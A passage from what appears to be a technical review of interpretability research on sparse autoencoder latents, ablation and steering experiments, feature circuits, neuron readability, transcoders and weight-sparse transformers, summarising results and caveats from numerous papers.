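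The most selective latents did not have the largest effects when removed. The latent for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, but removing it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. For the "Jane" latent, the ratio was 19 and the drop was 1.16 logits. Across ten latents, the correlation between ratio and effect was −0.56. With so few points, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in eleven, so we can safely conclude only that a high ratio does not guarantee a large effect.

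The effect also depends on the wording. Munigety rewrote the prompts in the form "After John and Mary arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". The latents stayed almost as active as before, and still perfectly separated prompts with their name as the answer from prompts without it. But removing one now cost 0.42 logits, compared with 0.89 for the original wording in the same round of tests. (The gap between 0.89 and the earlier 0.67, for nominally the same measurement, gives an idea of how much these figures vary.)

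In image classifiers too, a latent can show where important evidence is while carrying little of that evidence itself. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose eight latents that correspond to parts such as landing gear and cabin windows in a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft. Setting one of these latents to zero across the whole image lowered the correct family's logit by 0.098 on average and never changed the answer. Blurring the region around the point where the latent was most active lowered the logit by 4.5 and changed the answer in 22% of cases, while blurring a random region lowered it by 1.1 and changed the answer in 4.5% of cases. Zeroing and blurring are not directly comparable, because the blur also destroys whatever other latents represent in that region.

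### Detecting an input and driving an output

A latent can be easy to interpret and still have little effect on the network's output, because its encoder and decoder do different things. The encoder determines when the latent is active, and researchers usually label latents by looking at the texts that activate them. The decoder determines what the latent adds to the activation, and so what changes when someone removes it. Training rewards only sparse, accurate reconstruction of activations, whether or not later layers use what the latent detects.

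Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each half with the model's vocabulary, using only the weights. Let $e_i$ be the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction. $W_E$ holds the vector with which each token enters the network, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Then

$$s_i^{\text{in}} = W_E\, e_i, \qquad s_i^{\text{out}} = W_U\, \text{norm}(d_i)$$

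give one score per token. High input scores mark tokens that tend to switch the latent on, and high output scores mark tokens whose logits it raises. Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic on one side if its top ten tokens there are similar in spelling and meaning and the scores concentrate on a few tokens. One latent in Gemma 2 9B, for example, favours "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

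In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in early layers recognise input tokens and almost none favour particular output tokens. The share that recognise input tokens becomes negligible a third of the way through the network, while the share that favour particular output tokens rises to over half at the last layer. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for input and output, both kinds are common near the first and last layers and rarer in the middle. On average, about a quarter of Gemma's latents favour a coherent set of output tokens. That share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng calibrated by inspection, though the pattern over depth changed little when they made moderate changes to the cutoffs.

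They also checked the output scores by ablation, removing 100 such latents per layer, each on the text where it was most active. The logit of the latent's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for matched latents without a coherent set of tokens. These are best-case effects because each latent was at its strongest and the token was the one its weights promote most.

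Other latents matter without favouring any token. Some change which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how much attention it receives from later ones. When Liu and Deng removed latents whose weights suggested such a role, the corresponding attention typically changed at least nine times as much as it did for matched controls. An experimenter who measures only the logits of a few likely answers could easily miss this effect.

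The difference between reading and driving also affects probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B while the model answered "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. If the probe has weights $w$, its reading is approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i),$$

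so each latent contributes its activity times its alignment with the probe. Tiwari and colleagues removed different sets of 16 latents and counted how often the answer flipped:

| Latents removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest effect on the answer according to its gradient | 5.4% |
| High on both of these lists | 12.1% |
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading, counting activity | 17.6% |
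| Random | 0.8% |

Alignment alone is a poor guide because it ignores how active a latent is. A latent with an alignment of 2 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the probe's reading, while one with an alignment of 0.5 and an activity of 10 adds 5. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, they used the probe to find the most influential set of latents. Their result is therefore evidence against ranking latents by direction alone, but much weaker evidence against using probes to find influential latents. Removing the latents did not make the model honest. In a breakdown of 90 flipped answers, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

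Some ablations do not measure the effect on the model's behaviour. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) remove latents that help a probe predict whether an AI agent needs a tool, but then rerun only the probe. They point out that this tests the probe and does not establish what causes the agent to call the tool.

### One feature removed in many contexts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measure how a latent's effect differs between contexts, with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. For each context $c$ in which latent $j$ is active, they run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place, run it again with latent $j$ set to zero, and subtract:

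$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \text{logits}(\hat h^{(c)} \text{ without } j) - \text{logits}(\hat h^{(c)}).$$

The result is a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Dividing it by its length leaves its direction, $v^{(c)}$. Up to 64 contexts give a cloud of directions for each latent, and the method classifies the shape of this cloud. It begins with the average similarity between pairs of contexts,

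$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} v^{(a)} \cdot v^{(b)},$$

which is 1 if removing the latent always shifts the logits in the same direction. If this value is too low, the method looks for a single axis along which the effect has both signs, then for a few distinct directions, then for a space of at most eight dimensions that holds most of the cloud, and finally for a stable average with low-dimensional variation around it. Some remaining clouds get a looser label, such as "diffuse", and others get none.

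Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like latents from pointer-like latents by their function. A value-like latent is tied to fixed information. For example, a latent for Paris might have similar effects in a question about capitals and in a discussion of tourism. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. Suppose that removing a copying latent lowers only the logit of the word to be copied, which is "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next. Any two effects are then perpendicular, so $C_{\text{ray}}$ is 0. With 64 different words, even the best eight dimensions capture only an eighth of the cloud.

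The experiments used three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka) for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The value-like latents came from RAVEL's questions about cities and countries, where a learned mask selects latents that help change a city's country. The pointer-like latents were active on at least 90% of the prompts in one of four tasks:

- Literal Sequence Copying repeats a string of random words and asks for the word that followed it the first time.
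- Word Content attaches arbitrary labels to sets of trigger words, so that a list containing "smell" and "produce" might call for the answer "find".
- PrOntoQA applies rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin".
- Token Translation asks for a translation after several examples. It is a mixed case, because the answer also depends on vocabulary that the model has learned.

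Adding up the three dictionaries, and leaving out value-like latents with fewer than eight usable contexts, gives these counts:

| Shape of the effects | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| One axis with both signs, or several distinct directions | 0 | 26 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Diffuse or high-dimensional | 74 | 2,589 |
| No shape fits | 159 | 5,960 |
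| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Only about 1% of pointer-like latents and 0.2% of value-like ones have a single consistent direction of effect. Value-like latents more often than pointer-like ones have effects confined to a few dimensions, with proportions of 14% in the ReLU dictionary, 36% in TopK and 30% in Matryoshka. But over half the latents of each kind fit no shape, and Hoang and colleagues caution against extending their conclusions to these.

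The test is also strict, because it compares effects on the whole vocabulary. Suppose that removing a latent always lowers "France" by 1 logit, but also shifts other tokens by a length of 2, in a direction that differs between contexts. Any two effects have a similarity of $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. The method would not find a consistent direction, even though the effect on "France" never varies. Someone who only wants to suppress "France" could still use this latent, but the side effects would be hard to predict.

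### Removing a whole set

A scattered effect is not necessarily a weak one. Hoang and colleagues also removed all the pointer-like latents for a task together, at the last token of prompts that the model had answered correctly. This table gives the accuracy that remained, with the number of latents removed in brackets:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
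| Word Content | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| PrOntoQA | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Token Translation | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

The control was to remove random sets of latents of the same size and with similar activity. Removing nine TopK latents cut accuracy on Word Content from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the matched random sets left it at 93.6%. At the other extreme, removing five ReLU latents barely affected copying, leaving accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random sets.

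The contrast with GPT-2's name latents is smaller than it looks, because the nine latents for Word Content are active on nearly every prompt. Removing them takes away about nine relevant latents each time, while removing the ten name latents takes away at most one. The damage also depends partly on how a dictionary divides up the activity and which latents pass the 90% threshold. On PrOntoQA, removing 20 Matryoshka latents did far more damage than removing 78 ReLU latents from the same model. The experiment does not show what each of the nine Word Content latents does alone.

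Removing more latents does not always change more answers. Tiwari and colleagues removed latents that ranked high on both of their lists. The share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 latents removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the last ones had been pushing the answer the other way.

### How well single features steer

The usual benchmark for amplifying latents is *AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues. The model receives an ordinary instruction while an experimenter steers it towards some concept. A second language model then rates the response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept ($C$), on whether it follows the instruction ($I$) and on fluency ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean,

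$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. This prevents an experimenter from getting a good score by steering so hard that the model produces only incoherent text about the concept.

Wu and colleagues found that SAEs steered worse than simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this, reporting that SAEs steer almost as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weights, if a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents. At least part of the shortfall therefore seems to come from how the latents were chosen and labelled. But supervision removes one of the main attractions of SAEs, that nobody has to specify the concepts in advance.

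Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, examined whether dictionaries with more readable latents steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. For readability, they used the automated interpretability score from SAEBench. They then compared the ranking by readability with the ranking by steering score, using Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, this is

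$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The correlation between an SAE's readability and its steering performance was 0.298, so the more readable of two SAEs steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent among the densest (−0.05).

Perhaps readability would predict more without the latents that cannot steer anything. In 2025, Arad and colleagues distinguished input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Their output score measures how much amplifying a latent raises the rank and probability of the tokens its decoder direction favours. Wang and colleagues instead select latents by how much amplification changes the probability of the most likely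 next token, whatever that token is.

Both kinds of selection helped. On Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with the new criterion, and the order was the same on the other two models. These scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2. Some of the gain from 0.233 to 0.328 may come from trying several groups of latents and keeping the one that steers best.

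Selecting latents by the new criterion lowered $\tau$ to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so discarding latents that steer poorly did not reveal a stronger link. These figures compare whole dictionaries, so they do not show whether the more readable latents within one dictionary steer better or worse than the rest.

### Ablation against steering as evidence

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) study how Gemma 3 4B represents the speaker, who may be the default assistant, a role the user assigns or a character in a story. They prefer steering to removing latents one at a time (ablation), because ablation misses redundant latents. They argue that it understates a latent's role because an SAE can split one concept over several latents, and because the model can recover the same information from other tokens. In a preliminary check, removing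 one latent rarely changed behaviour that they already knew was connected to it.

A small example shows why steering avoids this problem. Suppose a later layer triggers some behaviour whenever its input along one direction exceeds 3, and three latents each contribute 2. Removing any one reduces the total from 6 to 4, so the behaviour continues and all three appear irrelevant. But on a prompt where none of them is active, adding one at twice its usual strength contributes 4 and triggers the behaviour.

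Many directions other than the one a layer reads would also trigger the behaviour if added strongly enough. For example, a vector of length 40 with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to the direction the layer reads still contributes 4 along that direction. Successful steering shows that adding a vector can produce the behaviour, but the model may never use the latent that way.

In their main test, Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted a latent's direction at every token, at twice the latent's peak activity, and generated 72 responses in six groups of 12. A latent passed if, in at least two groups, at least 10 of the 12 responses showed the same change. As a control, they put 50 random directions per layer through the same test, at strengths drawn from the latents' peaks. At layer 9, 72% of the random directions passed, as did 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. Passing is therefore weak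 evidence that a latent has any special role.

The content of the steered text better distinguished latents from random directions. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no coherent effect across most groups, compared with 21% to 26% of the latents. Fifteen latents made role-play or story characters behave like an assistant, but no random direction did. At layer 9, eight of 108 latents had this effect, so about three of the 36 random directions would have had it at the same rate. At the two later layers, the effect was so rare that its absence among random directions is only weak evidence that they differ from latents.

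Steering with a latent may have a distinctive effect that does not match the latent's normal role. Steering with one latent at layer 9 made the model comment on how to write a story, as an assistant might, instead of writing one. Yet the same latent is active in every ordinary request for a story, and the model normally responds to those by writing the story. Negative steering is even further from normal conditions because a latent's value is never below zero. Subtracting twice its peak value where it is inactive produces an activation that the latent could never produce itself.

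Danilov and colleagues also ran a gentler test, steering at a quarter or half of a typical peak. They measured how far steering moved the model's activations between those typical of the assistant and those typical of role-play, then subtracted the shift expected from random latents with the same alignment. Some latents that make writing more literary moved the activations 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations further towards role-play than expected, measured at the layer where each had its largest effect. This is better evidence because the strength is closer to normal and the control is closely matched, but it concerns internal activations, not the text the model writes.

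To deal with splitting, an experimenter can remove the activation's whole component along a direction, whichever latents contribute to it, instead of removing one latent. When Tiwari and colleagues did this with their truth probe's direction, 18.1% of answers flipped, compared with 12.1% when they removed the 16 latents that were high on both lists, so those latents accounted for about two thirds of the direction's effect. More than four fifths of the answers stayed the same even without the direction, but the model may have recovered the information elsewhere, because the direction was removed at only one layer and one token.

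## How many features or neurons a task needs

Single latents usually account for a small part of a behaviour, so researchers look for a small set that accounts for most of it. They call this set a sparse feature circuit when its members are latents. Measuring every latent's effect by ablation would take one run of the model per latent, and the dictionaries for one model can hold hundreds of thousands of latents. So researchers estimate all the effects at once, keep the latents with the largest estimates, and use ablation only to test the resulting set.

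### Finding a sparse feature circuit

Marks and colleagues worked out the method on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the metric $m$ is the logit of the right verb form ("have") minus that of the wrong one ("has"). A paired sentence differs only in the number of the subject ("The secretary near the cars"). The search has five steps:

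1. Split the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer into SAE latents and a reconstruction error. The errors stay in, so the model's output does not change. Every latent and every error, at every token, becomes a node.
2. Estimate how much each node affects $m$.
3. Average the estimates over many sentence pairs and keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate and filter the connections between nodes in the same way.
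5. Mean-ablate everything outside the circuit on new sentences and compute its faithfulness.

For the second step, let $a$ be a node's value on the original sentence and $a'$ its value on the paired one. The true effect is the change in $m$ when the model reads the original sentence with the node set to $a'$. The simplest estimate is

$$(a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where the gradient $\partial m / \partial a$ is the rate at which $m$ changes with $a$. If the latent falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is −0.4. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all nodes.

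This estimate fails when an effect levels off. Suppose a latent adds its own value to $m$, but never more than 1, and that its value is 2 on the original sentence and 0 on the paired one. Swapping the value lowers $m$ by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two values. In this example the gradient is 0 for half of the way and 1 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is $0.5 \times (0 - 2) = -1$, which is correct. Marks and colleagues used ten points because the simple estimate understated effects in the earliest layers. Both methods change one node at a time, so they can miss redundant nodes.

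Averaged over four sentence structures, fewer than 100 nodes were enough to recover most of the model's performance on new sentences, while recovering half took about 1,500 neurons. Ablating a few nodes destroyed the model's ability to choose the right form, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. These tests left out the first two layers because nodes there mostly respond to particular words, and the new sentences contained different words. The counts therefore exclude many of the components that recognise words.

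The circuits also include error nodes. Each is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues repeated the test without these nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing the residual stream's errors did the severe damage mentioned earlier and lowered the best performance that any number of latents could reach. The low count therefore depends on keeping a part of the activity that nobody has interpreted.

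A circuit that a person can read may be even less faithful. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. They found two pathways. One detects the subject's number and promotes matching verbs everywhere. The other uses latents that detect the clause boundary to carry the number to the end of the clause, where the verb should come. The algorithm is plausible, but the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, so about four fifths of the performance depends on nodes outside it.

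### A replication and a fairer count of neurons

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with a different coefficient. Their method, relevance patching, treats parts of the network that make it nonlinear as constants while it works backwards from the output. For example, it treats a neuron's nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number, the output divided by the input. In the example of the effect that levels off, an input of 2 gives an output of 1, so the coefficient is 0.5 and the estimate is again −1, this time from a single backward pass. (It is exact here because the paired value is 0.)

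The improvement can be large in bigger networks. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, the correlation between estimated and true effects rose from 0.006 with simple gradients to 0.956 with relevance patching. On subject–verb agreement, relevance patching again found that about 100 latents account for most of the performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons are needed for half. Removing the residual stream's SAE errors again severely reduced performance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same model and SAEs as Marks and colleagues, so their result supports the way of choosing nodes but does not show that other SAEs would give equally small circuits.

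The figure of 1,500 neurons may also make neurons look worse than they are. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of the model's vectors, including those of an MLP layer's output as well as the neurons proper in the middle of the layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of neurons proper were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates on the same agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. With relevance patching, which closed most of the remaining gap to SAE latents, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

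This result removes the main numerical argument for latents on this task, at least for the larger models that Arora and colleagues studied, but it does not correct the Pythia count. The list of 200 neurons also leaves out the connections between them. When Arora and colleagues selected connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 to pass 80% faithfulness.

They also traced how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method found 257 neurons, not counting 12 that they excluded by hand. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say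 a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Small sets of neurons can therefore have large and specific effects, but the diagram of 23 neurons leaves out about nine tenths of those the method found.

### Whether the same units recur

A circuit for a task is an average over prompts, and the average may describe few of them well. Li and Subramani tested this by extracting a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, consisting of the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits $C_i$. They then measured reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

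$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {1, 3, 7, 8}. Units 1, 2 and 3 each appear in at least two of these circuits, so they form the task's circuit. They make up three quarters of the first prompt's circuit and half of each of the others, so the average reuse is 58%.

Li and Subramani also measured specificity, the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit minus its average loss without another task's circuit. They had already found that circuits of attention heads and MLP layers are barely specific. Circuits of neurons are much more specific, at 27 to 29 percentage points across five models, but they are not consistent. Their median reuse was about 4%, compared with 78% to 89% for circuits of heads and layers.

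SAE latents might have been expected to combine the two virtues. In Gemma 2 2B, they came out close to neurons:

| Unit | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Most of the latents' advantage over neurons in reuse came from one task, two-digit addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. On science questions and Boolean logic, latent reuse was only 2% to 5%. Increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 65,000 latents per layer did not raise reuse on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried it.

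The average task circuit had 226 latents, compared with 2,242 neurons, and removing either did similar damage. Much of this tenfold difference comes from the selection rule. For each prompt, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000, but only the top 10% of the latents that differed between the prompt and its altered version, or about 1,100 to 3,100. They did not search for the smallest set of latents or neurons that would do the same damage.

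The SAEs also left part of the variance in activity on these prompts unexplained, from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. Li and Subramani computed this error on the intact prompt and held it fixed while they removed latents, so at layer 22 over half of the variance stayed in place whatever they removed. This may make latent circuits seem less necessary than the underlying features are.

In the name-completion task, Li and Subramani removed the 256 latents that most prompts shared, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed each prompt's own top latents, the right name became at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. This fits Munigety's finding that each name in GPT-2 has its own latents. A circuit built only from shared latents can therefore miss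 the ones that select the name.

The circuit found for a task depends as much on the attribution method as on the prompts. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. When the units were attention heads and MLP layers, the circuits found by integrated gradients and relevance patching for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. The circuits found by integrated gradients for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method may therefore change the circuit more than changing the task does.

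Under these conditions, a small set that passes the ablation tests is one adequate explanation of an average over certain prompts. Researchers could call it "the" explanation of the task only if they also showed that other methods find much the same set and that it works on individual prompts. There could still be a common algorithm despite the low reuse, because the model could use different latents for different names while those latents play the same role, but a list of latents would not reveal that algorithm.

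### Whether neurons are already readable

If neurons and latents give equally specific circuits, the main argument for dictionaries is that latents are easier to interpret. Marks and colleagues recruited people online, who rated latents as significantly more interpretable than neurons. But researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, now argue that neurons in modern networks are much more interpretable than researchers had assumed.

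Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that presents a working hypothesis, attributes neurons' reputation for being hard to interpret partly to old architectures and weak tools. For example, the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons stood for broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis would predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

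For language models, the essay includes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, as "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

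Much of the change depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's history connects these triggers, though they might look unrelated on a list of texts. Cammarata calls this growth into neighbouring meanings recursive generalization. The estimates also depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the percentages as precise.

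*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the essay, tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, only a few of which run on each token. The paper sorted each neuron's activations into modes according to which other neurons drive it and which use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

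They support the claim of sparse effects with an ablation, in which removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations of neurons in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Few activations seem to matter much, but the remaining 7.8% can still be many. In Gemma 2 2B, 7.8% of the MLP neurons would be nearly 19,000. A small rise in average loss also matters. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.2, as in the earlier example, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2.0 would be equivalent to training with about half the compute.

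Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe each neuron. Using the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the alternative was random text. This test is easy, because even a vague description such as "American geography" would separate most texts about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, the model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the ablated neuron with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the network uses. It applies mainly to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated roles.

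The blogger testingthewaters (2026) replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that such results depend on the texts used to obtain them. An explanation is most useful when a model does something new, but ordinary documents mostly call for familiar behaviour. The blogger therefore recommends testing on harder material: patterns the model must learn from the prompt, nonsense, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to make the model break its rules. The blogger also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

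The reply reports no experiments, so it does not show that neurons become harder to interpret on such texts. But it identifies a real gap, because a neuron could have one clear role in 99% of its strong activations and another in an unusual prompt, and neither the average loss nor a description based on common texts would reveal the second role. The objection applies equally to dictionaries, because researchers also use particular texts to choose and label latents.

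### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons and transcoder features directly in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They turned an MLP layer into something like a transcoder by keeping only its strongest neuron activations, about 50 per token, and treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units. On its own, this was a poor replacement for the layer. In Gemma 3 4B, its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output.

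The result changed when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, although the transcoders still explained substantially more variance. Some of what the transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the linear map was trained to reduce the divergence, whereas an ordinary transcoder is trained only to reconstruct the layer's output.

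Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder latents are near copies of neurons. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models from 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 6–37% of the dictionary but 58–83% of all activations. These proportions depend on the transcoder's training. In the TopK transcoders they trained themselves on one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up only 13–25% of activations.

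Neuron features were also more reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders of 32,000 latents from different random starting points, about 9,800 latents in one had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million latents, only 22,000 had a match, and just under half of those were neuron features. Making the transcoder 32 times larger little more than doubled the number of matched latents. This weakens the idea that larger transcoders keep revealing more real units of the model, though a latent might lack a match because the second transcoder divides the same feature differently.

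Another test compared how the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. Neuron features alone matched the MLP about as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the other latents reached only about 0.05. A similarity of 0.3 is low, so even the whole transcoder follows the MLP's local behaviour loosely. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features that matched 28 known arithmetic neurons cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

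Transcoders still have advantages over neurons for rare and narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons in an ordinary model and 20.1% for neurons in a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has many more of them. In another case, the model represented "red" with three neurons that also responded to unrelated things, and transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons gave a cleaner account.

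Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder when Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled from the whole range. This helps to reconcile Goodfire's results with the older view of neurons, because Goodfire concentrates on strong activations. Leaving out the weak ones is reasonable if they hardly affect behaviour. If they matter together, or on rare prompts, an explanation based on strongly active neurons will be incomplete in the same way as one that ignores an SAE's errors.

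### Models trained to be sparse

The model itself can also be trained so that its circuits are small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few input and output connections.

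The circuit for each of 20 simple tasks was the smallest one found that kept the loss below a target when everything else was mean-ablated. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on code. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a component reads or writes, so it is much smaller than an attention head or an MLP layer. Two neurons in an early layer read the opening mark. One detects that there is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the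 second to the end of the string, where that second signal determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict the model's errors. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far. If the model counts this way, a long list should dilute the signal, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should inflate it. Both changes to the prompt made the full sparse model fail as predicted, and long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score on familiar prompts, because the researchers predicted behaviour that they had not used to find the circuit.

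Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Even in these models, some nodes have several roles, especially in harder tasks. To study ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. They describe this result as preliminary, and it does not show that the two models use the same circuit throughout.

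A method that needs less compute limits how many neurons are active without restricting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest stay active at each token. The model's neurons scored 0.866 on an automated test of readability, where guessing would score 0.5. Neurons scored 0.605 in an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.667 in an ordinary model of the same width, so most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than the number of neurons.

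The model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues found a circuit of 11 neurons that preserves 95% of this probability when all other neurons are set to zero. Some of the 11 respond to words such as "something", one responds to hunger, and others promote verbs. Without these neurons, a fifth of the probability remains, so the circuit is not quite complete. On 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, and for 14 of the prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability.

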